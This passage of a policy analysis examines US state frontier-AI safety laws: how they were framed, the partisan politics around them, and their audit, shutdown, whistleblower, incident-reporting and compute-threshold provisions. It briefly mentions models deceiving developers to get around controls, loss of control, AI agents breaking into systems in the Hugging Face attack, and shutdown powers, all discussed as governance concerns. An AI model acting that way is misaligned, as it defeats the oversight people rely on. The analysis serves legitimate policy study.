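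The same-week comparison also can't show whether Congress or the public led. Congress's tweets predicted the public's with about the same statistical significance as the reverse, and a news story could have prompted both. Schiff ran a second analysis that used earlier weeks to predict later ones. Public tweets explained 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, while Congress had no such influence on the public. He warns against treating the results as proof of causation.

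The clearest change in the data was in Congress, where the share of AI tweets about ethics rose from almost none in 2017 to about half in 2019. Among the public, it rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Members of Congress must have picked up most of their interest in ethics from sources other than people tweeting about AI, perhaps advocacy groups, academics or the press. The public tweets also came from users of the #AI hashtag, who were not a cross-section of voters, and many of them probably had a professional interest in the technology.

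A framing that becomes common in Congress can spread to state legislators. *Bottom up top down*, a study of more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 on all kinds of issues, found that state legislators consistently responded to debates in Congress. They also responded to the public in their own states. So a state legislator may start talking about AI as a race with China because members of Congress do, even if no constituent has raised it.

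### Who says it, and who answers

In politics, the effect of an argument is hard to separate from the effect of who makes it. When the White House wrote to oppose the Utah bill, Republican legislators read its objections and also learned where their president stood. The bill's failure doesn't show which of these mattered more.

Schiff and Schiff sent all their emails from the same think tank, so the sender can't explain any difference in responses to the ethics and competition emails. If the ethics emails had come from a civil rights group and the competition emails from a defence contractor, a difference could have been due to either the message or the sender. But the results may not apply to other senders. To measure both effects, a researcher would have to send each argument from at least two senders, such as the White House and a university.

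The source of a message seems to matter to legislators. In four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced them more than a passionate citizen advocate or a professional lobbyist did. The experiments were not about AI, but they suggest that Newsom's expert group may have helped SB 53 partly because of who its members were.

A framing's effect also depends on how opponents reply. Suppose that 50 of 100 legislators favour a safety bill. If they hear only that it could prevent a catastrophe, ten more support it. If they hear only that it would help China, ten of the original supporters drop out. If they hear both arguments, support might stay at 50. An experiment that tested only the first argument would show a ten-point gain, which could disappear in a real debate.

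Framings can make support for a bill more partisan even if they don't change the total. Suppose a legislature has 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, and 25 members of each party support the bill. If the catastrophe argument wins over ten Democrats and the China argument loses ten Republicans, the bill still has 50 supporters, but 35 are Democrats and 15 are Republicans.

Before each set of questions, Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents read a short text that gave about equal space to the benefits and risks of AI. They still preferred safety by 12 points, so the preference holds after at least a mild reminder of what AI might offer. A lobbying campaign would put much more pressure on people than a short text in a survey, though.

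### How large are the effects, and do they last?

The measured effects of framing on AI policy range from no detectable difference between ethics and competition framings in the email experiment to 12 points for a safety label. None of these figures measures an effect on legislators' votes.

It is less clear how long the effects last. Schiff and Schiff tracked responses to an email and a webinar soon afterwards. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed people only once, and expect people's preferences to change as they gain experience of AI. Schiff's second analysis looked back only two weeks. A state bill can take months to pass, so an effect that faded within two weeks would help a sponsor only if it came just before a vote.

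Events may have changed support for AI regulation more than any framing has. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

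This wasn't an experiment, and Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other causes. But the 18-point rise in a year is larger than any effect the framing experiments found, and the more sceptical party changed most. It also suggests that a sponsor may gain more from waiting for a good moment than from changing the framing. Politicians still compete over how to interpret an incident after it happens.

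### Why doesn't support become law?

In 2023, 74% of local officials wanted AI regulation, but states passed few AI laws. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills that year and enacted 14, according to Hatz and colleagues. Three years later, only three states had full frontier laws.

Part of the gap arises because local officials could support regulation in a survey without having to write it, pay for it or face the companies it would affect. Most of them (57%) thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% didn't feel well enough informed to make them.

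Support also falls when the question is more specific. Across both surveys, 72% of officials favoured rules to make sure AI systems are safe, robust and fair, but only 52% favoured auditing hiring systems for bias. Such audits are much closer to what a bill like Colorado's required.

Democrats and Republicans had similar views of most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of regulating it. A safety framing may therefore not increase Republican support for regulation, since Republicans already agree with Democrats about most of the risks.

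Public opinion puts less pressure on legislators than you would expect from the headline numbers. People in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey preferred safety rules, but on average they also gave positive ratings to rules that aimed at innovation or that companies would write themselves, so a politician who offered a voluntary agreement instead of a law could still expect some public approval. The preference for safety was also 8.5 points weaker among people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs than among people with none of these, and most legislators probably resemble the first group more.

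Existing rules may also reduce demand for new ones. Cremaschi and colleagues found that Germans' support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. If the same is true of Americans, voters who believe that California or a White House accord has dealt with the problem may be less supportive of new rules in their own state.

Surveys also count everyone equally, while a single governor can stop a bill that most legislators support.

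## How did AI safety become a matter of party politics?

In the early 2020s, Democratic and Republican state legislators disagreed more about how to regulate AI than about whether to. In December 2021, the two researchers behind the email experiment and a colleague, Robin Jacobson, invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey, reported in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Of those who replied, 65% thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans.

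Only 129 legislators from 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%, and none were from California or Texas. Those who replied were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. About a third were Democrats, so each comparison between the parties depends on roughly 43 Democrats.

### What sets one party against a bill?

Jacobson and colleagues also studied four state measures that passed between 2019 and 2022. From these and the survey they identified four *partisan triggers*, aspects of a bill that can divide legislators by party:

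- The *problem definition* is what supporters say the bill will fix. Both parties backed bills about transparency and privacy, but racial bias tended to divide them.
- The *policy tool* is what the bill makes people do. Both parties accepted notices and consent forms, while stronger requirements lost Republican votes.
- The *stakeholders* are the people who lobby and testify. Republicans gave private companies much more weight than Democrats did, though both parties were willing to hear from academics on specific questions.
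- The *policy subsystem* is the area of policy that legislators attach the issue to, along with its usual interest groups and arguments. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For self-driving cars, the figures were 28% and 31%.

AI touches so many subjects that a bill's sponsor can often choose which policy area, or subsystem, to work in. Jacobson and colleagues use the term *subsystem shopping* for pursuing a goal in whichever area has the most favourable politics.

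One case is a 2019 Idaho bill on pretrial risk assessment software, which helps courts decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The bill's supporters first argued that the software could hide racial bias, and the bill required proof that the software was free of bias. One legislator denied that the bias existed. A representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers said the existing bail system was the real injustice.

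The bill's Republican sponsor then emphasised a different problem, that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, and this testimony helped turn a debate about criminal justice into one about the government's use of AI. Legislators removed the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased but kept public access to information about it. The Republican-dominated legislature then passed the bill unanimously.

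The supporters won that agreement by giving up the bias test. They also had help from a trade group for bail insurers, which was central to drafting the bill. Its members stood to gain because they lose business when courts release defendants without bail.

Parties that agree on a mild rule may not agree on a stronger one. In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against making some of those employers report applicants' race. Jacobson and colleagues call the earlier agreement a possible "pseudo-consensus", because Democrats may have seen the first law as a step towards more regulation, while Republicans may have wanted to stop there. The frontier laws also mostly require disclosure, so support for them could likewise fail to extend to stricter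 rules.

Opponents can also weaken support for a bill by associating it with a more divisive issue. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, describes the Trump administration warning against "woke" state laws such as Colorado's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. Colorado's law was about discrimination, but New York's is about catastrophic risk. Calling both "woke" brings a law about frontier AI into an argument that already divides the parties.

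### Did the work change along with the names?

The international AI summits dropped the word "safety" from their names after the first one. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in 2023, France the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India the AI Impact Summit in 2026. CSIS says the focus of international meetings has also shifted, from safety and governance to sovereignty, investment and adoption.

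The national institutes also dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's replaced it with "security", and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But CAISI kept its earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and added three companies in 2026.

Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack involves the same work whether the institute calls it safety or security. The newer terms fit less well with harms such as discrimination, which have no obvious connection to national security. The change of name may therefore have narrowed the range of harms that the institutes study, even as the number of companies with CAISI agreements grew from two to five.

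The federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 is similarly mixed. It calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", but also for research on controlling AI systems and more testing of frontier models. CSIS counted 55 uses of the word "security" in it.

### What changed after Claude Mythos?

The security argument became much more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic released its Mythos model to a restricted group. The model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own.

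According to CSIS, the White House then considered, for the first time under this administration, having the government review the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said officials were studying a possible order under which companies would release such models "after they've been proven safe". Such an order would have gone further than the laws in California, New York and Illinois, none of which requires proof of safety before release.

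The order issued in June was much weaker. It set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to their models before release. CAISI's new testing agreements were also voluntary.

The government did use compulsion once, on 12 June, when it issued an export-control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. The directive didn't specify how Anthropic should assess the models' risks.

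The security framing thus led an administration that opposed AI regulation to act within about two months. It also favoured particular remedies, in that federal officials gained early access to models but the public gained no new right to read safety frameworks or incident reports. State laws could provide that right, but earlier in the year Republican leaders in Utah had argued against such a law on national security grounds.

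### Why did Utah's bill fail?

Doug Fiefia's bill, HB 286 (Utah Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, 2026), was close to California's SB 53. It used the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same ten topics for a company's safety plan. Its maximum fines matched New York's.

The main addition was a child protection plan, which a large developer would have had to publish if its chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. The developer would also have had to report incidents in which the chatbot seriously harmed a child.

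Fiefia focused his argument for the bill on protecting children. *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that he told a House committee about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT and whose family has sued OpenAI. Fiefia promised "no government pre-approval" and said he had already removed a mandatory outside audit. The trade group TechNet objected that combining child safety with technical rules for frontier models made parts of the bill unworkable.

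By the standards of Jacobson and colleagues, the bill was well suited to a Republican state. It presented the problem as child safety, it relied mainly on disclosure, and parents spoke for it. President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws had also made an exception for child safety. The committee voted 8 to 0 in favour of the bill on 27 January (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

White House officials then urged Fiefia to drop the bill. Axios' *Scoop: White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) reports that they spoke to him several times over about two weeks and offered no changes that would make it acceptable. On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs put the opposition in writing. Its one-sentence *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda.

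Sources disagree about when the bill stalled and whether it reached the Senate. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) says the House majority leader moved to "circle" the bill, or put it on hold, a few days after the memo. But PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a legislative tracker's record, dates the hold to 5 February, a week before the memo. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill died in the Senate, but neither PRIA nor a second tracker, from the advocacy group Better Utah, lists any Senate action.

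If the trackers are right, the memo didn't cause the hold. The earlier conversations might have, since Axios reports that they began around the start of February. The memo probably made it harder to bring the bill back. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), a Utah child-safety advocate said the memo created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom" the bill. On 6 March the House filed HB 286 with the bills that had not passed. Keith writes that Fiefia withdrew it, but the trackers show no separate withdrawal.

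Utah's Republican leaders attributed the White House's objection to national security concerns. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand concerns about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security" (Cabrera, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, 2026). The bill's text does little to support that argument. It excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and let companies redact information to protect national security. It also allowed Utah's AI office to set up alternative procedures if the federal government adopted equivalent or stricter reporting rules. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, also cited national security but didn't explain the concern when reporters asked (KUER, *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026).

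Utah legislators were more willing to regulate chatbots alone. On 20 February, eight days after the memo, the House passed Fiefia's separate bill on companion chatbots by 68 to 1, according to PRIA (2026). But a Senate vote on it failed 12 to 15 in March.

Sponsors in other Republican states retreated in the same direction. Axios' *Scoop: White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026) describes bills in Nebraska and Tennessee that originally resembled the California and New York laws. White House officials contacted legislators in both states, and both bills ended up covering only chatbots. The Tennessee sponsor, Ken Yager, told a committee he had amended his bill at the White House's suggestion. The sponsors had moved their bills to a politically safer subject, child protection, but lost the rules on frontier developers.

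### Why did Illinois Republicans vote yes?

Illinois's SB 315 drew only five votes against in May 2026, even though it included the outside audits that Fiefia had removed from his bill. Some Republican legislators were clearly willing to regulate frontier developers, even with a fairly strong policy tool.

Control of the legislature may explain part of the difference. Republicans controlled the Utah House, so the White House could pressure the leaders who decided whether HB 286 got a vote. Democrats controlled the Illinois legislature, where a Republican couldn't have stopped SB 315 by voting no. So the near-unanimous vote may overstate how much Illinois Republicans wanted the law.

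Timing may also have helped Illinois. Utah's bill died about a month before Anthropic released Mythos, while Illinois voted when concern about frontier models was much higher. Two bills aren't enough to separate the effect of timing from that of party control.

Fiefia's next attempt may help to do so. He plans to bring the bill back in the coming session, when he will be a senator. He beat a sitting Republican in June's primary with 69.5% of the vote, so Republican voters evidently didn't punish him much for defying the White House, although a local primary depends on many other issues.

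Keith reports that Utah legislators are considering mandatory audits. But at the December panel, Fiefia said the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, leaving children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. That division is hard to reconcile with HB 286, which covered both catastrophic risks and harm to children.

### What do voters in each party want?

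Three polls from October 2026 put support for more AI regulation above 60% among both Republicans and Democrats. The University of Georgia surveyed 1,000 likely voters in the state for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026). The other two polls were national. One is *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, and the other is an AP-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

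| Poll | View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Georgia | The government should do more to regulate AI | 82% | Not reported | 61% |
| Navigator Research, national | There should be more AI regulation | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| AP-NORC in the Los Angeles Times, national | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | Not reported | About 50% |

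Democrats are more worried about AI and more supportive of regulation than Republicans, but the difference is one of degree. In Navigator's survey, Republicans were more likely than independents to want more regulation. In Georgia, the gap was wider on new data centres, which 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed.

Higher figures deserve some caution. When Fiefia announced his bill, he claimed that 90% of Utah voters supported it (Utah Policy, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*). A sponsor has a reason to publicise a favourable poll, and the public had not yet heard the White House's objections.

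In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, the White House's main argument, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say so.

Polls conflict on which party benefits from the issue. AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from September, reported a significant advantage for Democrats. The pollsters may have worded the question differently, and Rasmussen surveyed voters rather than all adults. If voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic issue, Republican legislators will find it harder to support a bill like Fiefia's.

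For now, politicians can probably ignore these preferences without losing many votes. Navigator found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but still rank it below inflation and the economy.

### Who is spending money on AI policy?

AI companies and their allies have more direct ways to get politicians' attention. According to KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* (2026), two AI-focused super PACs spent a combined $1.3 million on Utah's congressional primaries. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. Public First, which has ties to Anthropic, favours stronger AI safeguards, while Leading the Future, which has ties to OpenAI, opposes a state-by-state approach to AI policy.

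This money was spent on primaries, where candidates compete against members of their own party. It also reflects a division within the AI industry. But $1.3 million is the total for both groups in one state, so it can't be used to tell which side spent more or whether the spending changed any result.

### Does the divide run between the parties or within them?

The open conflict in 2026 was largely among Republicans, but the results look partisan because all three full frontier laws come from states that Democrats control.

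On 3 March, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked President Trump to ease the pressure on states pursuing AI laws, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge; State Republicans Push Back* (2026). *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), a commentary in the conservative Washington Examiner, called Fiefia's bill "measured". In Florida, Republican Governor Ron DeSantis backed an AI bill that passed the Senate, but House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, refused to bring it up because he shared the White House's view.

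Conservatives have also challenged the administration's claim that states are creating a chaotic patchwork of rules. Hayden examined 276 AI-related state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33, from 12 states, specifically regulated those that develop or use AI. Those 33 laws may still conflict with one another, but they suggest a much smaller problem than the 1,200 bills a White House adviser cited.

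Democratic governors and legislators have mostly disagreed about how strict a law should be, while Republicans disagree about whether states should regulate frontier developers at all.

The parties still differ on how much power to give the government. In the survey of state legislators, Republicans were 31 percentage points less supportive of building up the government's AI expertise. That difference may affect whether a bill creates a new office or requires audits, but Republican leaders' deference to the White House better explains why the House never voted on HB 286 after a Republican committee unanimously approved it.

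The White House's position has been unstable. In mid-September, Trump called concerns about AI a "hoax", while Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, was asking Congress for mandatory safety reports (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). Two weeks later, Trump signed the accord in which AI companies promised to bring in outside auditors. Republican legislators who wanted to follow Trump's lead could have found support in the same month for dismissing the risks or for asking companies to check them.

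## Does technical merit decide which provisions spread?

Party politics helps explain which frontier AI bills pass, but legislators add and drop individual provisions along the way. If technical merit decided which provisions spread, they would be the ones that reduce the most risk for what they cost.

The table compares five provisions across SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed, the three state laws, and the EU's rules. The entries for the state laws come mainly from their texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the act published by the Illinois General Assembly. The entries for SB 1047 and the EU come mostly from CSIS.

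| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Annual audit | Optional, but large developers must describe how they use them | Same as California | Annual audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation for companies that sign the code, with two exceptions |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
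| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors | Yes, for staff who handle serious risks | None | Yes, for staff who handle serious risks | Yes, mainly through a separate EU directive |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Training-compute threshold | 10^26 operations, costing at least $100 million | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, and regulators can add smaller models |

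All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Why did audits survive only in Illinois?

Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety framework and reports on its own compliance. An outside auditor could notice if the developer skipped a test it had promised to run. CSIS quotes Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the EU code, as insisting that companies should not "grade their own homework".

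The case against audits is that there is no agreed way to audit a frontier developer, and few people outside the companies have the expertise to do it. Auditors also need to see material that could help an attacker or a competitor.

The texts differ on what outsiders should check. SB 1047 and the Illinois law call for an *audit*, which checks whether the company complied with the law and its own framework. The EU code calls for an *evaluation*, which tests the model itself, for example by trying to get it to help with a cyberattack. An evaluation is better evidence of danger, because a company can comply with its own framework even if that framework is weak. But a company that signs the code can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find suitable experts. Industry complained that even with these exceptions, the provision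 went beyond the AI Act.

Illinois legislators included provisions in the law to address some of the objections. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

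The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the trade group TechNet complained that no national standards exist for this work. It is also unclear whether "financial interest" would cover a joint business like the one between Anthropic and its first outside evaluator, Accenture.

Technical merit doesn't explain why Illinois kept its audit requirement and California didn't. California's version dealt better with the shortage of auditors because it would have started in 2030, two years after Illinois's, but legislators cut it.

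Auditing methods can't have matured much in the eight months between the final votes in the two states. But Illinois legislators had public support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and they voted after the Mythos model had raised concern about frontier AI. New York's bill also began with an audit requirement, which legislators removed after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. Audits were still contentious among some industry groups when Illinois legislators voted to require them, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*.

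### The shutdown requirement

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its copies and its modified versions. If a model were carrying out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered, being able to stop it quickly would matter more than any published document.

The main technical objection to a shutdown requirement is that developers can't switch off copies of a model that others have downloaded after its weights were released. SB 1047's final text limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control. A sudden shutdown could still disrupt hospitals or other users that depend on a model.

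The shutdown requirement was one of the bill's most controversial provisions, according to CSIS, and later state bills left it out. CSIS adds that EU legislators never considered a mandatory shutdown power, even those who wanted the strictest rules. The case for one grew stronger after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, but all three state legislatures had already passed their laws.

A developer could still promise a shutdown plan voluntarily. SB 53 requires the developer's framework to describe how the company responds to serious incidents, but lets the company decide what that response is.

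### A cheap provision that New York left out

CSIS calls whistleblower protections "highly effective but low-cost". An employee may know about a failed safety test long before any outsider does, and the protection places little burden on an employer unless it wants to retaliate.

The main technical worry is that employees could leak trade secrets or security details. The laws limit this risk by specifying who may receive a disclosure. The Illinois bill, as the General Assembly published it after its first passage, protects employees who go to the state's emergency agency, the attorney general or a federal authority, or to managers and certain colleagues who can act on the problem. It does not list outside evaluators, who figured in the dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals.

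California and Illinois also protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

New York's RAISE Act lacks whistleblower protections, though a provision this easy to comply with should have spread everywhere if technical merit were decisive. CSIS reports that the bill's first version included them and that legislators later removed them. The removal came before Governor Hochul negotiated her changes, because the version passed in June 2025 already lacked the protections, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Hochul's negotiations added much of SB 53's text but not its whistleblower section, perhaps because other New York laws already cover these employees.

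### How quickly should a company report an incident?

A short deadline gives officials and other developers more time to guard against the same failure. But after three days, a company may not know what went wrong, and the people who could find out may still be trying to contain the damage. The state laws partly address this problem by letting companies amend their reports later.

MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* compares the 72-hour deadline to the one for reporting cybersecurity breaches. The figure didn't come from research on AI. The EU code instead sets deadlines by type of harm, giving companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

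Later adopters don't always choose the weaker option. New York kept its 72-hour deadline when it adopted much of California's text. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White describe that deadline as a marked departure from California's rule. Illinois then chose New York's deadline over California's. CSIS lists 15 days for Illinois, but the enacted law gives 72 hours.

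The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. In all three states, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A company must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If AI agents break into another company's systems without hurting anyone, as in the Hugging Face attack, their developer may not have to report the break-in unless the agents deceived the developer in this way.

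The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered more incidents. Gluck lists among them a critical failure of technical controls and a model acting without a user's request, if they showed an increased risk of critical harm. New York kept its short reporting deadline but dropped many of the incidents it would have applied to.

### What does 10^26 measure?

The threshold in the state laws counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model, including any later fine-tuning. It is a total, not a speed. For a language model, engineers often estimate the main part of it with a simple formula:

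Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

President Biden's 2023 executive order used the figure to decide which developers had to report to the federal government. California legislators then used it in SB 1047. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the figure later appeared in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law.

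SB 53 requires a state department to review the definition every year. Under the law's criteria, a developer should be able to tell before training a model whether the law will apply, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the result. The 10^26 threshold does well on the first two, because a company plans its computing budget in advance and has only one number to compare.

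Outsiders have trouble checking which models exceed SB 53's compute threshold, because companies often keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI estimates that only three models, from xAI and OpenAI, were above the threshold in May 2026. Taken literally, that estimate would put Anthropic, the developer of Mythos, outside the law.

A deeper problem is that compute is a useful guide to a model's abilities only while training methods stay roughly the same. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year (an invented rate). A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched next year with 5 × 10^25, half the threshold, so the new model's developer could fall outside the law even though the model is equally dangerous.

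New York legislators tried to close this gap. Their original bill also covered models made by *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, if the computing power cost more than $5 million. CSIS thinks they were responding to DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model released in January 2025 that reportedly cost $6 million. But the bill would still have missed small, powerful models built in other ways.

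New York's final act dropped the distillation clause. It now uses California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Matching California's definition seems to have mattered more than covering small models.

The EU applies basic documentation and copyright duties from 10^23 operations and its strictest duties from 10^25. A 10^25 threshold also takes longer to become outdated than a 10^26 one. At the invented rate above, a developer would need about three years and four months of progress to match today's 10^26 model with 10^25 operations.

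The EU's AI Office can also designate smaller models for the strictest duties. This addresses the objection in Governor Newsom's veto message that smaller models might be just as dangerous, but it means a developer can't be sure before training that its model will avoid those duties.

California considered a weaker version of this power. Under an earlier draft of SB 53, the attorney general would have told the legislature if smaller developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, but couldn't have extended the law to them without new legislation. Under the final version, the Department of Technology only recommends changes to the definitions, starting in January 2027.

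### Can a modest law still be the right choice?

A legislature may have a good reason to pass a weak law when nobody knows which strong rules would work. Ziosi and her co-authors call this an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious risks. They defend SB 53 as a way out because it produces evidence that later laws can use. Under this approach, which they call "trust but verify", companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

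Suppose, as an invented example, that a strict rule is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, so passing it now has an expected value of zero. A disclosure law does 1 unit of harm but lets the legislature learn whether the strict rule would help. If the legislature passes the disclosure law first, and then the strict rule only if it would help, the expected gain is 5 − 1 = 4 units.

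The result depends on how reliable the disclosures are. If they point to the right answer with probability *p*, the expected gain is:

5 × *p* − 5 × (1 − *p*) − 1

At 80% reliability, the law is worth 2 units. At 60%, it breaks even, and below that it does more harm than good. The example also assumes that no catastrophe happens while legislators gather evidence, and that they act on what they learn.

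AEI starts from a more market-friendly position but reaches a similar conclusion. It considers mandatory transparency the right first step in regulating a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it makes the missing provisions more important. Audits make companies' disclosures more reliable, whistleblowers can reveal what companies leave out, and a broad definition of an incident gives officials more cases to learn from. A state that drops these provisions saves companies some trouble but gets worse evidence. Ziosi and her co-authors accept part of this criticism, writing that California will need stronger outside evaluation and better reporting of serious incidents.

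Some of the authors have professional ties to the approach, which give them useful knowledge of the law but also a reason to hope it succeeds. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the expert group that first proposed the approach and now works at Anthropic. Another author has joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

### What has SB 53 produced so far?

There is little official evidence on compliance yet. Starting in January 2027, a year after SB 53 took effect, California's emergency office must publish summaries of safety incidents and the attorney general must report on whistleblower disclosures. New York must start publishing incident reports in January 2028, and Illinois must publish its first by January 2029.

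In the meantime, the public can read companies' frameworks and the reports they publish with new models. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no one has to approve the justification.

The quality of companies' evidence is harder to judge. METR criticized one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which is a poor basis for judging compliance across the industry, but the criticism does show why publication alone isn't enough.

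California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack isn't clear evidence about SB 53 either, because public nuisance and unfair competition are general claims that don't depend on a law about frontier AI.

Even the January reports will leave gaps. Large developers regularly send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Individual incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the emergency office will anonymise and aggregate them in its summary. A legislator in another state may learn how many incidents California reviewed but not which companies had them.

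## Do early state laws help or hinder a national standard?

Congress began considering whether to override state AI laws before SB 53 existed. By December 2026 it still hadn't passed a national safety standard, but its proposals had changed a great deal.

Early state laws could make a national standard more likely. They give Congress a text that has already become law despite lobbying and a governor's objections. A company that complies with California's law also already does much of what a similar federal law would require, and each additional state law gives it another reason to want a single national standard.

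Early state laws may lead AI companies to push for a federal law that overrides them and puts little in their place. Congress could also copy a weak state law and leave it unchanged for years, or its members could free-ride on California by deciding that the state has already dealt with the problem.

If early state laws help a national standard, federal proposals are likely to contain more safety duties as more states act. If early laws mainly provoke preemption, the proposals are likely to take more power away from the states.

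### Did the frontier laws provoke preemption?

The first big attempt at preemption came too early for the state frontier laws to have caused it. In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that state legislators, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, almost three months before California's governor signed the state's frontier law, SB 53. Broader state AI laws such as Colorado's may have prompted the moratorium.

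A senator could reject a ten-year freeze and still support a shorter one, or one that came with federal rules, so the vote doesn't mean that 99 senators wanted the states to regulate AI.

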